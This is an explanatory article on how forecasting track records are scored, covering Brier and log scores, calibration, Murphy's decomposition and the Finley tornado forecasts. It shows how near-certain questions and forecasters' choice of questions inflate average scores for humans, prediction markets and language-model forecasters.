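# How Near-Certain Questions Inflate Forecasters' Track Records, and What the Records Say About Rare AI Events

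## What is a forecasting track record, and how is it scored?

A forecasting track record is a collection of past probability forecasts and their outcomes, usually summarized as one average score. The US Weather Bureau was scoring experimental rain forecasts this way by 1950. Today amateur election forecasters, prediction market traders and software built on large language models all accumulate such records, and people use them to decide whose forecasts to believe. Most of these forecasts are "judgmental", a term that *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) contrasts with statistical forecasting. Judgmental forecasters reason from news, reports and past cases to a probability, while statistical forecasters fit a model to numerical data.

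### Questions that can be settled

A track record depends on agreement about what happened, so forecasters work on questions with a date and a rule for deciding the answer. The usual form, according to the *FAQ* of Metaculus, an online platform where thousands of people post probabilities on such questions, is "Will (event) X happen by (date) Y?" The question's writer also writes its resolution criteria, which state what counts as a Yes and often name the source that will be used to decide. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract, because two careful readers who understand them differently are in effect forecasting different things. A question about the United States' score in a named freedom index for 2050 is specific enough to use, unlike "When will the United States collapse?"

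When the outcome is known, an administrator resolves the question as Yes or No. If the facts remain unclear, the administrator resolves it as Ambiguous, and if an assumption behind the question does not hold, the administrator annuls it. Ambiguous and annulled questions don't count towards anyone's score.

### Scoring one forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

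The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. An 80% forecast scores ln 0.8, or about −0.22, if the event happens, and ln 0.2, or about −1.61, if it doesn't. The best possible score is zero, and all other scores are negative.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | −0.001 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | −0.01 |
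| 80% | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 20% | 0.64 | −1.61 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.91 |

The log score penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong much more heavily than the Brier score does. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9%. The log score improves by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and worsens by 2.3 if the forecaster is wrong. The Brier score would worsen by less than 0.02. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, so Metaculus accepts nothing below 0.1% or above 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. Metaculus chose log scores partly because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters a good deal.

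A record averages these scores over many questions. One question is almost no evidence of skill, since the outcome a good forecaster puts at 80% will fail to happen one time in five. Luck can still affect the average a lot over a few dozen questions. *Brier Score*, a short explainer from Entropic Thoughts, says that someone who averages 0.21 in the long run can score 0.16 in a 30-question competition by chance alone.

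The Brier score is named after Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his score runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly double the modern one. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the best-known human forecasting tournament used this original scale. The tournament's scores therefore have to be halved before they are compared with recent ones.

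Brier's illustration used ten forecasts of rain, which averaged 0.19 on his scale, or 0.095 on the modern one. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who could not tell the wet occasions from the dry ones would have done best to say 30% every time, scoring 0.21 on the modern scale. That 30% is a base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. In practice nobody knows the frequency for the coming period, so a forecaster has to estimate it from older records, as Brier assumed a forecaster with no other knowledge would. The rain forecasters scored 0.095 rather than 0.21 because they knew something about particular days.

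### Why the score has to be proper

Brier worried most that forecasters would start "playing the system". He observed that they often find it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to work out the weather. He wanted a formula under which a forecaster trying to get the best score would give the forecast they believed.

Statisticians now call a formula with this property a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definition. A rule is proper if a forecaster can't expect a better score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. It is strictly proper if they expect a worse score from reporting any other probability. Metaculus and most other forecasting sites use "proper" to mean strictly proper.

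A few lines of algebra show that the Brier score qualifies. Let q be the probability that the forecaster believes and p the one that the forecaster reports. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so moving p above or below q makes the expected score worse. Easy questions affect an average score through the first term, which depends on how uncertain the event is.

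Some plausible-looking alternatives fail this test. One such rule scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the correct outcome, so 80% on an event that happens scores 0.8. Metaculus applies this rule to the question of whether a fair die will land on six. The honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average, while a dishonest forecast of 5% scores 0.80. Under the log score, the honest forecast does better, averaging −0.45 compared with −0.54 for the dishonest one.

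Percentage correct, the measure most people would think of first, has a different defect, which is that it doesn't reward forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. It is computed by rounding each forecast to Yes or No at 50% and counting how many are right. If a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely, reports of 51%, 80% and 99% all round to Yes and have the same 80% chance of counting as correct. Because the honest report does as well as the others but no better, the measure meets the weak form of Gneiting and Raftery's definition but not the strict form. The Brier score gives the honest report the best expected score, 0.16, compared with 0.244 for 51% and 0.196 for 99%.

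Percentage correct ignores how likely a forecaster thought an event was, which matters most for unlikely events. A forecaster who gives a bank failure a 1% chance and one who gives it 40% both count as having said No, although a depositor would want to know which of them to believe. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) accept percentage correct as a sanity check but reject it as a primary measure.

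### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given 10% happen about one time in ten. To check calibration, an evaluator groups forecasts into bins, such as those near 10% and those near 20%, and compares each bin's probability with the share of its events that happened. Brier published a table of these comparisons for 85 rain forecasts. The observed frequencies rose with the stated probabilities but did not match them closely enough, and he concluded that the forecaster should adjust the probability scale.

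A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question on whether each will become Pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because one in a hundred is elected. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. This forecaster looks worse calibrated, because one in five of the "10%" candidates won and none of the "0.5%" candidates did, but the forecasts are plainly more useful. They also get a slightly better Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better). The first forecaster lacks what Gneiting and Raftery call sharpness, the concentration of probability on particular outcomes. They argue that forecasters should aim for as much sharpness as calibration allows.

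### Who keeps records

The most famous human records come from a series of tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Five university teams competed to put probabilities on geopolitical events, such as who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe how their team, the Good Judgment Project, gathered over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events. At the end of each year, the team picked out the 2% who had been most accurate on questions that closed within the year, called them superforecasters, and put them to work together. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend a similar process for finding such people: recruit thousands of forecasters, ask them 100 or more questions that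 will resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%.

Metaculus keeps track records for its human forecasters both as a crowd and as individuals. For the crowd, it computes a "community prediction", the median of users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones, and scores it as if it came from a single forecaster. It hires the best individuals as Pro Forecasters and offers their services to clients. According to Metaculus, every Pro Forecaster has forecast on at least 176 resolved questions, and the median is over 900. Metaculus' *Pro Forecasters* page cites work on respiratory disease for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

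Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi get their probabilities from prices. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays one dollar and trades at 80 cents, people read the price as an 80% chance, and they can score it like any other forecast.

The newest track records belong to language-model forecasters, which are large language models that give probabilities for future events, alone or with search tools and other software. The simplest kind gives one answer to one prompt. The AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater, is more elaborate. Several copies of a model work on the same question independently. Each searches a news database repeatedly, using earlier results to choose the next search, then writes out its reasoning and a probability. These runs can differ considerably, since one may miss a key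 article and another may use the wrong base rate. A supervising copy then reads all the reasoning, runs more searches to settle disagreements, and produces a combined probability. Finally, a statistical correction moves that probability away from 50%, because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50% and may give 60% where 85% would be right.

Within each run, the system usually turns evidence into a probability informally. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.4 gathers evidence, weighs it in prose and then names a probability without deriving it. The paper proposes computing a starting probability from an explicit model and adjusting it factor by factor. *LEAP* (2026) takes a related approach, in which the system collects all its evidence before calculating a probability from it.

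When a machine makes its forecasts also matters. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, define a legitimate forecast as one that uses only information available before the decision time. People meet this condition by forecasting before the event. But developers of language models, who don't want to wait months for results, often test them on questions that have already resolved, so the answer may be in the training data or turn up in a search. Sometimes the fact that a question has resolved is enough to reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking a model in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the question has already resolved, the answer must be No. Live records, which start before anybody knows the outcomes, are therefore more trustworthy.

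### Somebody chose the questions

Every record is an average over a set of questions that people chose for their own reasons. Metaculus usually rejects a question if resolving it would take staff more than about 15 minutes, according to its *Question writing and submission guidelines*. Polymarket's questions lean towards cryptocurrency prices and sport because its users like to bet on them. In a breakdown of 6,402 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark for language-model forecasters, Paleka and colleagues found that 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts through a few fixed templates.

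The records are still useful, but their averages have limited meaning. Gneiting and Raftery hold that two forecasters' scores are directly comparable only if both faced exactly the same situations. Otherwise, the scores mix the forecasters' ability with how predictable their questions were. Rain, for example, is easy to forecast in Arizona, where most days are dry. Percentage correct has the same problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that "It gets 85% of questions right" is meaningless unless the reader knows how hard the questions were.

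People who consult a record compare forecasters, but they also treat accuracy on old questions as evidence about accuracy on a new one. This has some basis, because Mellers and colleagues report that superforecasters stayed accurate from one year to the next, which they wouldn't have done if luck had put them on top. But the later questions came from the same tournament as the earlier ones. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) were careful to describe such contests as showing who is more accurate "on which topics".

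A forecaster's track record may come from questions very different from the new one. Astral Codex Ten asked a commercial language-model forecaster, FutureSearch, how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. It answered 7%, after a five-minute search that drew on 212 sources and cost $8. A second system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the wording. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though all three could share a mistake. The essay expresses confidence in such systems' forecasts of next year's elections and wars, on which they have been tested extensively, but much less in their forecasts of slow, society-wide or very strange developments. Nobody can score the 7% until 2040, so for now the case for believing it rests largely on how the forecaster did on questions that closed much sooner.

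## Why do near-certain questions improve a forecaster's score?

A forecaster who knows the exact chance of every event still can't get a perfect Brier score, because events with a 30% chance sometimes happen and sometimes don't. This unavoidable error is large for coin flips and tiny for events that are almost sure to happen or almost sure not to. Forecasters can therefore improve their average score by answering more near-certain questions.

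### The best score a forecaster can expect

The expected Brier score is the sum of p(1 − p), where p is the true probability, and the squared difference between p and the probability the forecaster reports. The forecaster controls only the second term. Reporting p exactly makes that term zero, so the expected score cannot fall below p(1 − p). The expected log score has a similar floor.

| True probability | Best expected Brier score | Best expected log score |
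|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | −0.33 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.0475 | −0.20 |
| 2% or 98% | 0.0196 | −0.10 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.0099 | −0.06 |

These differences are large compared with the penalty for forecasting badly. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, calculates that an error of ten percentage points, such as forecasting 20% when the true probability is 10%, adds only 0.01 to the expected score. A perfect forecast of an event with a 20% chance has an expected score 0.07 higher than a perfect forecast of one with a 10% chance. In one of Hoessly's simulations of medical predictions, a model that knew every patient's risk exactly had a median score of 0.168. In another simulated population, a model that overstated the risks by ten percentage points scored 0.064,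 so anyone who chose the model with the lower score would choose the less accurate one.

Even careless forecasters do well on near-certain questions. Someone who gives a 10% chance to an event with a 2% chance still expects a better Brier score (0.026) than a perfect forecaster of a 20% event (0.16). A forum post, *A complaint about using average Brier scores*, calculates that when an event has a 10% chance, a forecaster has to say more than 50% before their expected score is worse than the best possible expected score on a coin flip. The post's writer had recently started logging predictions with colleagues and noticed a growing reluctance to forecast anything highly uncertain. A proper scoring rule only removes the incentive to misreport a probability, so forecasters can still improve their average score by picking easy questions.

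People who write questions can also inflate scores. The essay *Can you cheat the Brier score?* imagines a rival to Metaculus that copies its questions but makes the answers more obvious. For example, Metaculus asked whether SpaceX would land people on Mars before 2030, and the rival would change the date to 2020. The rival's forecasters would get better scores without being any better at forecasting.

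The essay's starting point was a podcast interview in which Anthony Aguirre of Metaculus described the platform's results over about half a year. The forecasts had been on the right side of 50% for 77 of 81 questions, with a Brier score of 0.072. Aguirre compared this with the 0.25 that anyone gets by always saying 50%. But 0.072 is also what a perfect forecaster would expect from a set of questions with true probabilities of about 8%. The score could reflect excellent forecasts of hard questions or ordinary forecasts of easy ones, and nothing in the two figures distinguishes these. (The essay doesn't suggest that Metaculus picked its questions to look good.)

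The "true probability" in these calculations is an idealization. Nobody can observe it for a single event, and a team with enough knowledge could perhaps predict most events exactly. In practice, a question's difficulty depends on what an informed person could find out at the time. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) separates the difficulty of getting better information (research difficulty) from the difficulty of predicting well from given information (judgment difficulty). Some questions look uncertain until a forecaster reads an article that nearly settles them.

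### Adding easy questions to hard ones

Two forecasters answer a set of hard questions, half with a true probability of 20% and half with 80%. The skilled forecaster knows which are which and scores 0.16 on average. The clueless forecaster says 50% every time and scores 0.25.

Now add easy questions with a true probability of 2%. Both forecasters say 2%, so both score 0.0196 on them. If 80% of the questions are easy, their averages are

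skilled: 0.8 × 0.0196 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.048

clueless: 0.8 × 0.0196 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.066.

The table gives the long-run results for other mixtures. For percentage correct, the clueless forecaster guesses Yes or No at random on the hard questions.

| Share of easy questions | Skilled: Brier score | Clueless: Brier score | Gap | Skilled: % correct | Clueless: % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.160 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 80% | 50% |
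| 50% | 0.090 | 0.135 | 0.045 | 89% | 74% |
| 80% | 0.048 | 0.066 | 0.018 | 94% | 88% |
| 95% | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.0045 | 97% | 96% |

Each forecaster's ability is the same in every row. With 80% easy questions, the clueless forecaster is "right" 88% of the time despite knowing nothing about any question that was in doubt. Their Brier score is 0.066, less than half the 0.16 that the skilled forecaster gets on hard questions alone. The clueless forecaster needs only 39% easy questions to match that 0.16.

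Researchers sometimes compare scores from different question sets even though they know the problem. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.1352 for OpenAI's o3, between two human scores from other studies, 0.149 and 0.121. The paper states that such scores are not directly comparable because question sets differ in difficulty, but still uses them as general indicators of accuracy. In the example above, raising the share of easy questions by ten percentage points improves the skilled forecaster's score by 0.014, about the gap between o3 and either human score. A modest difference in question mix could therefore account for the whole ranking.

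### Finley's tornadoes

Meteorologists encountered this problem in the nineteenth century. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, began forecasting tornadoes experimentally in 1884. From March to May, he forecast whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favored tornadoes, usually for eight hours at a time. The accuracy rates he reported were mostly above 95%. According to *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather research center CAWCR, his forecasts for some districts were 100% correct for all three months.

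| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. Of those correct forecasts, 28 were of tornadoes and 2,680, or 99%, were of no tornado. Within two months G. K. Gilbert pointed out that somebody who said "no tornado" every time would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%. Gilbert accused Finley of a "serious fallacy" by treating forecasts of tornadoes and forecasts of no tornadoes as equally difficult.

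But Finley did know something about tornadoes. They followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and only 0.9% of his other forecasts, so a tornado was about 33 times as likely when he forecast one. He also warned of 28 of the 51 occasions with tornadoes, while always forecasting "no tornado" would have warned of none. In 1890 W. S. Nichols pointed out that the more an event matters, the lower the probability that justifies a warning, and a 28% chance of a tornado is high enough to be worth a warning. Percentage correct therefore gave Finley a score that was far too high, yet ranked him below a rule that contained no information.

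Finley's critics proposed other measures, which gave very different results for the same forecasts. Gilbert left out the 2,680 occasions without a tornado that Finley had called correctly and divided his 28 correct tornado warnings by the remaining 123 cases, which gives 23%. The philosopher C. S. Peirce subtracted how often Finley gave a warning when no tornado came (3%) from how often he gave one before a tornado (55%) and got 52%. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle thought the basic mistake was averaging percentages over "heterogeneous classes" of predictions. Subtracting the successes expected by chance from such averages, he wrote, "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". In 1892 H. A. Hazen went further and said that near-certainties were not proper forecasts.

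### Separating the questions from the forecaster

Allan Murphy, who wrote the history of the Finley affair, had himself published a way of splitting up the Brier score in 1973. It starts by grouping forecasts by their stated probability. Let P be the probability stated in a group, f the share of that group's events that happened, and b the share of all events that happened. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

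| Term | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | average of (P − f)² over all forecasts | how far stated probabilities are from observed frequencies; lower is better |
| Resolution | average of (f − b)² over all forecasts | how well the forecasts separate likelier events from less likely ones; higher is better |
| Uncertainty | b(1 − b) | how evenly the outcomes divide between Yes and No |

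Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives an intuitive way to get the same three numbers. The uncertainty term is the score of a forecaster who always states the overall frequency b. The other two terms come from correcting the real forecaster's calibration, by replacing each stated probability with how often the events given that probability happened. Resolution is how much better the corrected forecasts score than the constant forecast, and reliability is how much better they score than the original forecasts. Siegert also cites a 2009 proof by Bröcker that every proper score splits into three terms of this kind, so switching to another proper score doesn't remove the uncertainty term.

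The uncertainty term depends only on the outcomes. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) attributes it to the forecasting environment rather than the forecaster. The term was 0.21 for the ten rain forecasts Brier used as an illustration.

On the hard questions of the mixture example, half the events happen, so uncertainty is 0.25. The skilled forecaster has a resolution of 0.09 and the clueless one has a resolution of zero. Both have a reliability term of zero, meaning perfect calibration. This is true even of the clueless forecaster, because half of the events they put at 50% happen. When 80% of the questions are easy, only 11.6% of all events happen and uncertainty falls to 0.103. At 95% easy, it falls to 0.042. The skilled forecaster's score improves from 0.160 on the hard questions alone to 0.027 on the mixture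 with 95% easy ones. The fall in uncertainty is larger than this improvement, because the skilled forecaster's resolution also drops from 0.09 to 0.015, which worsens the score.

The decomposition also shows that Finley's forecasts contained useful information but expressed it with far too much certainty. If a tornado forecast counts as 100% and any other forecast as 0%, his Brier score is 0.034, nearly twice the uncertainty term of 0.018. His resolution is small but real, at 0.0025, while his reliability term is very poor, at 0.019. If he had said 28% instead of "tornado" and 0.9% instead of "no tornado", he would have scored 0.0153, which beats the 0.0179 of a constant 1.8% forecast.

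The conclave example from Paleka and colleagues has the opposite pattern. A forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming Pope has perfect reliability and no resolution, so the whole score of 0.0099 comes from uncertainty. For a forecaster who gives five front-runners 10% each, worse calibration adds 0.0005 to the score and better resolution subtracts 0.0019, for a total of 0.0085. Even the first forecaster's score, which requires knowing only the number of cardinals, looks far better than the 0.16 of a skilled forecaster on hard questions.

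Murphy's decomposition works best when the questions are all of one kind, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. Forecasting tournaments mix questions about elections, epidemics and stock prices, and Merkle and Hartman explain that the results then depend on arbitrary choices about how to label the outcomes. Suppose someone rewords half of the easy questions in the 80% mixture to ask whether the event will not happen, so that the near-certain answer is Yes. Nobody's Brier score changes, but half of all answers are now Yes, so uncertainty goes back up to 0.25 and the clueless forecaster's resolution rises from 0.037 to 0.184. Merkle and Hartman deal with this by averaging the results over the possible ways of labeling the outcomes.

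The clueless forecaster had some resolution even before the rewording because it could tell easy questions apart from hard ones, which takes very little skill. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, illustrate this with an imaginary planet that has two islands, one warmer than the other, where day-to-day weather is completely unpredictable. The best possible forecast is each island's usual range of temperatures. When Hamill and Juras pooled simulated forecasts from both islands, three standard measures showed positive skill, and the skill grew as the difference between the climates grew. With very different climates, almost any forecast looked nearly perfect, so the measures could hardly separate good forecasts from mediocre ones. Hamill and Juras recommend analyzing each climate separately.

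Lopsided outcomes can also inflate language models' scores, as *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) found on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. Six models were given the text of each question and no search tools. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 onwards, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Always stating the overall frequency of Yes would have scored about 0.216, so more than half of the models' improvement on 0.25 required no knowledge of any individual question. The rest may be slightly inflated for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, because their listed training cutoffs fall between July 2025 and January 2026 and their training data could have included some of the answers.

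The topic of a question mattered more than which Claude model answered it. Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, while the overall scores of the four Claude models differed by at most 0.009. Geopolitics isn't simply easier, since there were only 34 geopolitical questions and the newer Opus 4.6 did worst on them. Still, two records could differ a lot because of their mix of sports and geopolitics rather than the choice of model.

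### If everyone answers the same questions

Near-certain questions may not affect the ranking in a forecasting competition, because competitors who answer the same questions all benefit from the easy ones. In the mixture example, the skilled forecaster leads in every row of the table. Paleka and colleagues, who are otherwise very critical of forecasting benchmarks, agree that the main purpose of a public benchmark is to rank models and that some flaws leave relative comparisons intact. A researcher choosing between two models for more questions of the same kind can reasonably rely on their ranking and ignore how high their scores are.

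The ranking of two forecasters is reliable only when one is at least as good as the other on every kind of question. Paleka and colleagues describe a set of 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly, cutting the score on those questions from 0.0475 to zero, but says 50% on the coin flips. Another has no special knowledge of the rare events but improves the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15. Their averages are 0.125 and about 0.10, so the forecaster who predicted every rare event ranks second.

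This happens because near-certain questions leave little room for improvement. For events with a 1% base rate, perfect foresight improves the score by only 0.0099 per question. Telling 40% events apart from 60% events, instead of calling them all 50%, improves it by slightly more, 0.01. The ranking in Paleka and colleagues' example also depends on the mix of questions. If rare events made up more than about 68% of the questions, the forecaster who foresaw them would win. The choice of questions therefore partly determines who wins, even though everyone faces the same set.

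Easy questions also make real differences between forecasters harder to detect. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives a bound for two forecasters who answer the same N questions. If δ is the root-mean-square difference between their forecasts, the gap in their average Brier scores has a standard deviation from luck of less than δ/√N. With 100 questions and forecasts that differ by about 0.1, the gap has to exceed 0.02 before luck is an implausible explanation. Real contests are often closer than that. In the two tournaments that the paper's author helped run with Brier scoring, less than 0.01 separated first place from third.

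The skilled and clueless forecasters differ by 0.3 on every hard question and not at all on the easy ones. On 100 hard questions, their expected gap of 0.09 is three times the bound on the standard deviation. If 80 of the 100 questions are easy, the gap is only 1.3 times the bound, and if 95 are easy, it is 0.7 times. Using this bound, an evaluator needs about 45 hard questions to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence, which means 225 questions in total when 80% are easy and 900 when 95% are. Similarly, the simulations in *comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* show that even 100 shared questions are often too few to distinguish a perfect forecaster from a worse one whose forecasts contain some random error.

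This calculation assumes that the two forecasters agree exactly on the easy questions. If they don't, the easy questions add noise, especially under the log score. Suppose that on 95 easy questions with a true probability of 2%, the skilled forecaster says 1% and the clueless one says 3%, so both are off by one percentage point. Each time one of these events happens, the skilled forecaster's lead in total log score is 1.12 smaller than if it hadn't happened. The skilled forecaster's better forecasts on the other five questions add only 0.96 to that lead, so a single extra surprise can outweigh them. Under the Brier score, the same surprise reduces the lead by 0.04, while the five hard questions add 0.45.

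Leaving out near-certain questions would make it easier to compare forecasters, but the record couldn't show whether events they give a 2% chance happen 2% of the time. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* recommends against questions so easy that all forecasters score about the same, or so hard that all of them fail equally. It also recommends including forecasts across the whole range of probabilities, because they help evaluators check calibration.

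## How common are near-certain questions in real track records?

Near-certain questions make up much of several well-known track records. An August 2026 analysis found that about half of the questions ForecastBench took from prediction markets and forecasting sites had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. On Polymarket, about three quarters of contracts were priced below 10% or above 90% the day before they settled. Some of these questions were already predictable when they were written. Forecasters who can choose their questions have reasons to favor predictable ones, and evaluators add to the problem by scoring forecasts made so late that the outcome is nearly clear.

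### Questions written in bulk

Polymarket settled 435,672 markets between January 2021 and mid-March 2026, according to ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026). Many Polymarket contracts belong to a group that covers a single question. An election with 30 candidates, for example, has one contract per candidate, and 29 of them must resolve No. Someone who answers No on every contract is right 97% of the time without knowing anything about the candidates.

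*Polymarket's Binary Markets Are Well-Calibrated. Here's What "92% Accuracy" Misses*, an unsigned analysis with data up to February 2026, covers 80,216 contracts that had a price on the day before they settled. Of these, 68,888 belonged to questions with several possible answers, and about 75% of those contracts had prices below 10% or above 90%. The other 11,328 were yes-or-no questions. The analysis reports that about 54% of them were in the same two ranges, but the counts in its table imply about 66%. Near-certain questions are those with prices below 5% or above 95%, so their shares will be somewhat smaller.

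Templates can have the same effect. Half of the 500 questions in each ForecastBench round are dataset questions, which software generates from data series. For example, a template that asks whether a country will have more than 50 armed clashes next month can produce a question about Switzerland as easily as one about Sudan, even if nobody doubts the answer. Paleka and colleagues counted 3,220 questions from a single conflict database, which shows how far a few templates can dominate a benchmark, but the count doesn't show how many of those questions were predictable.

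The other 250 questions in each round are market questions from Polymarket, Metaculus, Manifold and Infer. Each has a market price, which shows how settled the question already looked. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous author Dominus (2026) sorted 423,396 forecasts by the market price of the question and found that half were on questions priced within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Dominus describes this as half of the market questions, but the share of questions could differ a little from the share of forecasts, because a question that more systems answered counts more often.

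Another figure from the same analysis makes the claim plausible. On 3,175 resolved questions, the market price on the day forecasts were due had an average Brier score of 0.077, which is what a perfect forecaster would expect to score on events with about an 8% chance. If half of the questions were near-certain and the prices were well calibrated, the prices would have averaged between 0 and 0.0475 on that half, and therefore between 0.11 and 0.15 on the rest, which is normal for moderately uncertain events. This only checks that the claim is consistent with the scores, but Dominus links the code and ForecastBench's data are public, so anyone can repeat the count.

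The mix of questions also changes over time. Dominus' figures imply that the market price's average score was about 0.056 in April 2026, so the pool of resolved questions had become noticeably harder by August. The 57 resolved market questions that superforecasters had answered in July 2024 were harder still, since the market price scored 0.100 on them.

Paying clients may ask harder questions than platforms do. A forecasting company could build a reputation by writing questions that look harder than they are, and it has less opportunity to do this when clients choose the questions. But a client might also pay forecasters to watch for events it doesn't expect, such as a port closure or a coup, and a year of correct 2% forecasts would improve their average score.

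### Choosing what to answer

On most forecasting sites, people choose which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, show that forecasters who want a low average Brier score therefore have a reason to skip uncertain questions. Suppose a forecaster's average is 0.09. If a new question has a 20% chance of resolving yes, the best expected score on it is 0.16, so answering it will worsen the average in expectation even if the forecaster knows the chance exactly. The same is true of every question with a true probability between 10% and 90%.

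A forecast between 30% and 70% is certain to worsen an average Brier score of 0.09 or lower, because the error will be more than 0.3 whichever way the event turns out, and 0.3² is 0.09. The incentive to choose easier questions also gets stronger as the record improves. Sempere and Lawsen's theorem implies that a forecaster whose average has reached 0.0475 should answer only near-certain questions. Sempere and Lawsen object that a platform meant to get better predictions of things people need to know should not reward forecasters for choosing easier questions.

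Sites that compare forecasters with the crowd instead give good forecasters a reason to skip near-certain questions, even when they have valuable information about them. Suppose the crowd says 5% and one forecaster knows that the event won't happen. Saying 0% beats the crowd by only 0.0025 (the paper gives half that). Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more per question, so answering this one would shrink such a forecaster's average lead.

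If a site adds up these leads instead of averaging them, forecasters no longer gain by skipping questions, but they can gain by copying the crowd. The average of everyone's forecasts scores at least as well as the average forecaster, so even a person who knows nothing about a question can gain by entering the crowd's number. One of the two authors, then among Metaculus' top 50 forecasters, thought that under the site's 2021 scoring rules somebody could reach the top 100 within a few months by entering the community median without thinking.

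These results concern incentives and don't show how many people act on them. But forecasters do answer different questions. In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) collected all 441 yes-or-no questions that had closed by April 2019 on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The site's 23,530 forecasters had made 426,909 predictions on them, or about 18 each, including repeat forecasts on the same question. The average user therefore answered at most about 4% of the questions. For this reason, Zong and colleagues did not rank people by raw Brier scores.

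Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, asked whether good and bad forecasters select questions differently. They extended a psychometric model, like those exam boards use to estimate students' ability from their answers, to include data on which questions each person chose to forecast, and compared it with a simpler model. Good forecasters tended to select more questions than bad ones, and the selection data helped to estimate ability beyond what could be learned from the forecasts alone.

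This finding is about how many questions people answered, so it doesn't show whether good forecasters prefer or avoid easy ones. It does suggest that the best forecasters don't generally protect their averages by answering very few questions. The relationship could have several causes. For example, able people may enjoy forecasting more, or practice may make people better at it. Atanasov and Himmelstein also treat which questions a person answers or skips as a possible sign of skill, but stress that the relationships they examine are correlations.

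People also choose subjects they know about, and a doctor who answers only questions about epidemics may earn a good score through knowledge of the subject. But differences between questions seem to have distorted raw averages in the Good Judgment Project. *An IRT forecasting model* used three years of the project's forecasts to estimate each person's expertise while allowing for differences between questions. These estimates predicted people's Brier scores in the fourth year better than their raw Brier scores from the first three years did.

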